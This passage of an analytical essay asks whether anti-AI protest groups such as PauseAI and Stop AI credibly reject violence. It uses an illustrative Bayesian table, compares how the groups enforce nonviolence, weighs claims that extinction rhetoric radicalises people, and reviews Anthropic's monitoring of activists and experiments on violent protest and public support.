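P(sincere | act) = P(act | sincere) × P(sincere) ÷ P(act)

All the numbers in this table are invented. "Sincere" means that the group's leaders really reject violence, and P(act) is the chance of seeing the act from either kind of group, sincere or insincere. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the group is sincere.

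| What the reader learns | Chance if the group is sincere | Chance if it is insincere | Reader's new estimate that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It condemns an attack | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| It refuses to condemn the attack | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| It reports its own founder while hardly anyone else knows | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| It reports its founder when the story is about to come out | 80% | 60% | 57% |

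For the early report, the calculation is (0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.25 / 0.30, or 83 percent. The condemnation barely changes the estimate, but a refusal would lower it a lot, so journalists are right to ask for a statement even though they learn little when they get one.

In November 2025, Stop AI reportedly called the police about Sam Kirchner on the Monday, which resembled the early report in the table. Its public statement on the Saturday resembled the late report.

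Two members are the only source for the Monday call, so a reader should discount it. With the same invented numbers, the probability that a group is sincere is 83 percent if it made an early report and 36 percent if it didn't. A reader who is 70 percent sure that the call took place should therefore put the probability of sincerity at about 69 percent (0.7 × 83 + 0.3 × 36), or lower if she thinks that only an insincere group would invent the call.

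A sacrifice is evidence of a group's sincerity only if an insincere group would be less willing to make it. Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking OpenAI's door, which is good evidence that she believes AI is dangerous. But someone secretly open to violence might accept a week in jail just as readily, so her jail time is weak evidence that she rejects violence. Her decades of peaceful protest are better evidence that she does.

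### The six cases compared

| Case | Made beforehand? | Names the acts? | Moral reasons? | Enforced at a cost? | Authorities told? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's written rules | Yes; the protesters' code dates from 2024 or earlier | Threats and verbal aggression, but not sabotage | Tactical in the code; moral in a later essay | Little public evidence | Optional | The text, but not how PauseAI applies it |
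| Groups that break the law | Yes for Stop AI; no rule found for Pull the Plug | No | Mainly tactical | Members went to jail, but for blockades | Stop AI announced its February 2025 blockade | Partly, through courts and reporters |
| Stop AI's expulsion of Kirchner | Yes | Not defined, but an assault is violence on any reading | Yes; it wished no harm on anyone | Yes; it lost and publicly named a cofounder | Yes, by members' account; also the AI companies | Partly; the police could contradict it |
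| Statements after the April 2026 attack | The statements came afterwards, but earlier rules existed | PauseAI's names violence, intimidation and harassment | Yes for PauseAI; none quoted from the others | No; the suspect was not a volunteer | Not disclosed | No; the messages are unpublished |
| Yudkowsky and other researchers | Yes, since at least 2023 | Private attacks; he excepts lawful state force | Both, though the 2026 essay leaves the moral case out | Hardly applies to a writer | Another advocate warned AI companies about Kirchner | Yes; the essays are public |
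| PauseAI's break with PauseAI US | Partly; the code already banned verbal aggression | Attacks on character, which most people would not call violence | Both | Yes; PauseAI gave up an ally | Not relevant; nobody alleged violence | The email and posts, but not the motive |

Ranking these groups overall would be misleading because they have different strengths, which matter to different people. PauseAI has by far the most detailed rules, but the public has seen few examples of it applying them to anyone who seemed dangerous. Stop AI provides the best example of enforcement, although it never published a definition of violence. A volunteer deciding which group to join should probably care more about clear rules, while an OpenAI security guard needs to know whether someone in the group will call to warn of a threat.

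PauseAI seems to choose between moral and tactical reasons against violence depending on its audience, and others may do the same. John Sherman, the podcast host who had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction", publicly begged Kirchner not to use violence because it "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement", Techdirt reported. He may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade a desperate man who cared about the movement. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from one tactical appeal that the speaker has no moral objection.

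PauseAI's break with PauseAI US seems to be strong evidence under the "enforced at a cost" criterion, but the dispute was about insults. The break is good evidence that Maxime Fournes takes his broad reading of nonviolence seriously, and only indirect evidence of how he would handle a volunteer with a gun. Someone who is strict about insults is probably strict about threats too, but tolerating insults doesn't imply tolerating threats. Holly Elmore, for example, defends harsh personal criticism but turns away placards with blood on them.

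Public evidence can disappear. After Kirchner vanished, Sherman took down a 2024 interview with him and a documentary made with Stop AI that had about 60,000 views. Sherman may not have wanted to promote a man the police were looking for. The interview is part of the evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen trouble, and outsiders can discuss it mainly because Techdirt's writer had kept a copy.

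Members can also tell reporters something different from what the group announces. Stop AI said publicly that Kirchner might be a danger to himself or others. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, which relays reporting by The Atlantic, said that members did not think he was a danger to the public and were more afraid for his health. They may have become less worried after two quiet weeks, or the group may have deliberately erred toward caution in its statement, which is better than underestimating the risk of a shooting.

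### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote both the Techdirt article about Kirchner and her own newsletter, so the two reflect one critic's judgement. She argues that people who hear that extinction is close will come to see almost any step to prevent it as a small sacrifice, and that the most vulnerable of them may turn to violence. She told Goldman that Elmore is "never advocating violence", but she objects to the way Elmore raises the stakes.

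Her best evidence may be that she gave a warning almost a year before OpenAI's lockdown. In December 2024, she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to the American who mailed bombs to people he associated with modern technology. She had noticed how Kirchner talked. In a podcast that October he said, "I'm willing to DIE for this", and a later press release quoted him as saying that letting OpenAI continue was equivalent to allowing the murder of people he loved.

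Those quotations are less one-sided than they look. In the same podcast, Kirchner said he wanted to find an aggressive prosecutor who would charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder. That idea is extreme, but it asks for a court to deal with them. Also, a warning that some group might produce a violent person is fairly easy to get right eventually if it gives no probability or date.

Weiss-Blatt told Dawn (*Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, 2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Altman's home, was radicalised by talk of existential risk rather than by worries about jobs or the environment. If the allegations are true, the document attributed to him fits that claim. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went further and wrote that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" had always had the potential to cause violence.

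The groups reply that they offer a peaceful outlet, and Eliezer Yudkowsky defends open debate, but neither argument shows that the rhetoric is harmless. A warning can be true and still be dangerous to a few of the people who hear it. Weiss-Blatt also calls the discourse misleading, and much of the dispute depends on whether she is right. People will accept some risk of upsetting others to prevent extinction if they think it is a real possibility, but will see only the harm if they think it is a fantasy.

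Neither side has compared people who have heard that AI might kill everyone with people who are angry about AI for other reasons. The first group is very large, and Weiss-Blatt's two alarming cases cannot show whether it is more prone to violence than the second. The second group is large too. On 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* describes police records that include two men whom no promise by PauseAI would have reached. One threatened Anthropic employees' children because he thought the company had stolen his work, and the other said he would bring a pistol to get a refund.

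Liferaft, which scans social media and the dark web for large firms, counted seven times as many threats against AI chiefs and data centres in May as in late February. The number fell somewhat in June. Liferaft sells threat monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The increase is consistent with Weiss-Blatt's explanation, but also with anger about layoffs, electricity bills or anything else people dislike about AI. A follow-up could help distinguish between these explanations by sorting the threats by grievance and comparing each total with the number of people who share that grievance.

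Techdirt also cites the Zizians, a small group implicated in several killings, as a "murder cult" of people who fear AI. Futurism agrees that the group feared AI but reports that the killings had nothing to do with it. If so, the case is poor evidence that fear of AI leads people to attack its developers.

Émile Torres, who was acquainted with Kirchner, was more careful, telling The Atlantic that someone can hold an apocalyptic mindset and commit to nonviolence, but that the mindset "does incline people toward thinking" that any measure might be justifiable. This fits both Kirchner, who had promised to be peaceful, and Guido Reichstadter's remark about bullets. Torres also said that such rhetoric is everywhere in Silicon Valley. By that account, AI executives who have themselves predicted catastrophe share the responsibility.

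The groups' best answer to Torres is that the stakes can justify a measure only if it works, and Yudkowsky argues that attacks on AI companies would not work. This answer is reasonable for someone thinking calmly, but Torres is describing what people feel inclined to think, and people in that state may be bad at judging what works. Kaufmyn's conduct is evidence for the groups' side. She told reporters that extinction was a credible risk within three years, and she responded by sitting in front of a door. A survey asking people both how likely they think doom is and whether violence could be justified would be a better test than either anecdote.

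The outside judgement the groups like best is Mauro Lubrano's warning against confusing people who want to regulate AI with violent extremists. Elmore made much the same point when she told Goldman that people would learn "it's not so easy to paint [all of us] with one brush". The groups' published demands support the distinction, because a group that asks for a treaty or a citizens' assembly wants institutions to control the technology, and an extremist who wants to destroy it has no use for either.

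But Lubrano sorts movements by their aims, which cannot predict what every individual in them will do. He also told Dawn that it is "actually not that accurate" to call the attackers lone wolves, because they are embedded in a digital ecosystem. PauseAI had described the suspect in the Altman attack as a lone individual. Both descriptions can be partly right, since someone can plan a crime alone after years of reading what others write. The Dawn report found no demonstrable ties between the recent attacks and no claim of allegiance to a shared organisation, so the ecosystem is looser than a network that gives orders.

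### How companies and police respond

AI companies are already taking their own precautions. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024, and a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it tracks worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" to "catch escalation patterns early". Several people it reported to the police were already on its list. An outsider might wish Stop AI had monitored Kirchner in roughly this way, but Anthropic monitors people who have never joined any group and may not know about it.

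On 9 September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He called part of it a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment before publication. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*, the company said afterwards it was not building a predictive system to surveil activists and had never claimed to be. It described the work as normal physical security to keep employees safe.

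Boguslaw had three main pieces of evidence, and they support different parts of his claim:

- In a podcast, an Anthropic security manager recalled that Samdesk, a risk-detection company, had given an hour's warning that a protest near a travelling executive would start early. The team changed his route and brought him in through a service entrance. Nothing in the quoted passage suggests that the protest was about AI.
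- In the same podcast, a manager described the goal as "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". So the word "predictive" does come from Anthropic, but he was talking about threats in general. "Pre-crime" is the Prospect's term.
- A job advertisement asked for someone to track and investigate global threats, and listed activism among them.

The advertisement is the most reliable of the three, because companies write these carefully and anyone can read them. Another posting, Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, has a similar list, with activism between crime and insider risk. It also mentions a separate Protective Intelligence team that assesses individuals and groups who may pose a risk to staff. Anthropic did not dispute the wording Boguslaw quoted, and replied that activism is only one of many categories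 a security team watches.

A security team has good reason to know when a march will pass the building, but a legal march calls for a very different response from a bomb threat. Anthropic does not explain in the posting or in its reported reply how long it keeps a protester's name or what would put somebody on the list. The published evidence shows that Anthropic monitors protests and treats activism as a possible risk, but not that it has reported anybody to the police for peaceful activism.

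The example that attracted most attention was a threat against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?*, a man told the company's chatbot Claude on 14 August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei in his sights. Anthropic told the San Francisco police five days later. (Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* places the call to police in the previous year, but Clubic's dates are more specific.) The man said he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. No report connects him with a campaign group.

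Anthropic refused to show the police the man's full messages, citing its own policy. Boguslaw criticises the company both for reporting him and for withholding the evidence, although keeping a conversation private also protects the user. When a company does both, the police hear an accusation but can't judge how serious it is. PauseAI left the public in a similar position when it described its own suspect's 34 messages without publishing them. If Stop AI was slow in taking nearly five days to warn the AI companies about Kirchner, Anthropic was also slow in taking five days to report a message about a rifle, unless it only found the message later.

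Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said that a company faces serious liability if it stays silent and a crime follows. He expects companies to report too many people as the public grows to hate these companies, including some people the police should never have heard about. Campaign groups have had a similar incentive since April 2026, though they risk their reputation rather than a lawsuit.

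So far the police seem to have been more restrained than the companies. They made no arrest over the threat against Anthropic employees' children, though they recorded it as a terroristic threat. They also did not arrest a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's home and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". The man said he wanted to warn someone.

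Monitoring could make one of the six tests harder to pass. A PauseAI organiser worried about a volunteer might hesitate to phone Anthropic's security team if she suspects that the company will record her name alongside his. The companies could encourage such calls by publishing a contact for them and promising not to keep records on callers. This would take little effort, and people from these groups have already warned the companies at least once.

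### Experiments on violence and public support

The groups' tactical argument against violence is that it loses support. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in an online experiment with about 800 people, published in *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018). Participants read about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists were violent, participants found them less reasonable and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose. Violence by the white nationalists made little difference, apparently because hardly anyone supported them to begin with.

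That experiment concerns a group that is itself violent. After the Altman attack, PauseAI had to worry about someone else's violence, which people associated with its cause. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by the same researchers, examines a situation closer to PauseAI's. It reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the other group was and kept the description of the moderate group the same.

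The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics such as violence or property destruction. Radical demands did not have this effect. The moderates looked more reasonable next to the radicals, and participants identified with the moderates more.

A field study suggests that the effect also exists outside the laboratory, though it may be small. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Other news that week could have contributed to the rise, and blocking a motorway is very different from throwing a firebomb at a house.

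These results complicate the claim that any violence would ruin the whole movement. The 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues also left it unclear whether violent protest lowers support at all. A peaceful group might even gain from a stranger's attack if the public could tell the two apart. Outsiders therefore have another reason to discount condemnations, since a cynical group could benefit from issuing a loud one. The groups also have a reason to rely more on the moral argument against violence, which doesn't depend on experimental results.

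None of these studies varied whether the moderate group condemned the radical one, so they do not measure the effect of a disavowal. Researchers could measure it with a simple experiment in which everyone reads the same report of a firebombing, with one of four endings assigned at random: no response from a peaceful group, a plain condemnation, a condemnation that admits the suspect had used the group's server, or news that the group had warned the police about him beforehand. They would then ask people how much they trusted the group and whether they supported a pause. Testing the admission would be particularly interesting because a group's lawyers would probably advise against making it, but if the Bayesian argument is right, it should make the rest of the statement easier to believe.

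Polls about AI in general are weak evidence of how people see the protesters. In a Quinnipiac University survey of about 1,400 American adults in March 2026, 55 percent said AI was doing more harm than good, and those who were concerned about it outnumbered the unconcerned by more than four to one. Someone can share that concern and still think the people chaining doors are dangerous, or never have heard of them. The survey also took place before the attack on Altman's home. Dawn reported that many TikTok commenters played down or justified the attack, but people who post about a firebombing aren't a random sample. A pollster could ask separately about PauseAI and Stop AI, and include an invented group to see how many respondents claim to have an opinion of it.
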